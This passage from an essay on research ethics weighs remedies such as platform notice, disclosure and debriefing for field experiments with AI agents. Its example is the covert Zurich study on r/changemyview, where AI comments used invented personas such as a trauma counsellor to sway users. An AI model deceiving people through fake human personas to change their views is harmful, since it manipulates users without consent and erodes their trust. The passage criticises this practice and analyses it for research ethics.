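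Platforms may discourage AI agents from identifying themselves. In Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, a self-described AI agent complains that anti-bot systems block it whether or not it declares itself. Researchers could solve this by notifying the platform in advance, so that it can allow a labelled research account. In the Zurich case, neither Reddit nor the forum's moderators knew about the study beforehand. Reddit's chief legal officer, quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, said that the site's user agreement prohibited it.

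With advance notice, Reddit could have refused the study, or allowed it but ruled out the trauma counsellor persona. If Reddit had allowed it, the users would still have been unaware, so it would have remained a natural field experiment for them. But a platform's permission does not amount to its users' consent, and platforms that agree may differ from those that refuse. The notice also has to come before the agent acts. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple after the test but before publishing, so the company had time to prepare for imitators but no say over the test itself.

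| Remedy | Effect on the agent's place on the spectrum | Effect on the people's place |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Less natural, unless the deployed agent has it too | None |
| Saying that the sender is an AI | None, if the deployed agent does the same | Still natural, if deployed agents do the same |
| Saying that there is a study | None, if the agent doesn't find out | From natural to framed |
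| Advance notice to the platform | None | Still natural, but only on platforms that agree |
| Debriefing | None | None in this study, but people may be more suspicious in the next |

Debriefing is the only one of these remedies that doesn't change the experiment. It lets people complain, ask for their data to be removed, or reconsider an opinion that an invented trauma counsellor changed. It can't give people back their time, and for a supplier who received one confused order, reading a long explanation may waste more time than the order did. A short public notice would be enough for the supplier, but a rejected job applicant deserves a personal message.

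Debriefing participants also affects later research, as does somebody else revealing the study. List warns that research that deceives or harms people erodes trust and makes future samples less representative. Users of r/changemyview now have more reason to suspect that a persuasive stranger is a program. If researchers post covert AI comments there again, they will measure persuasion in a community that the first study has changed.
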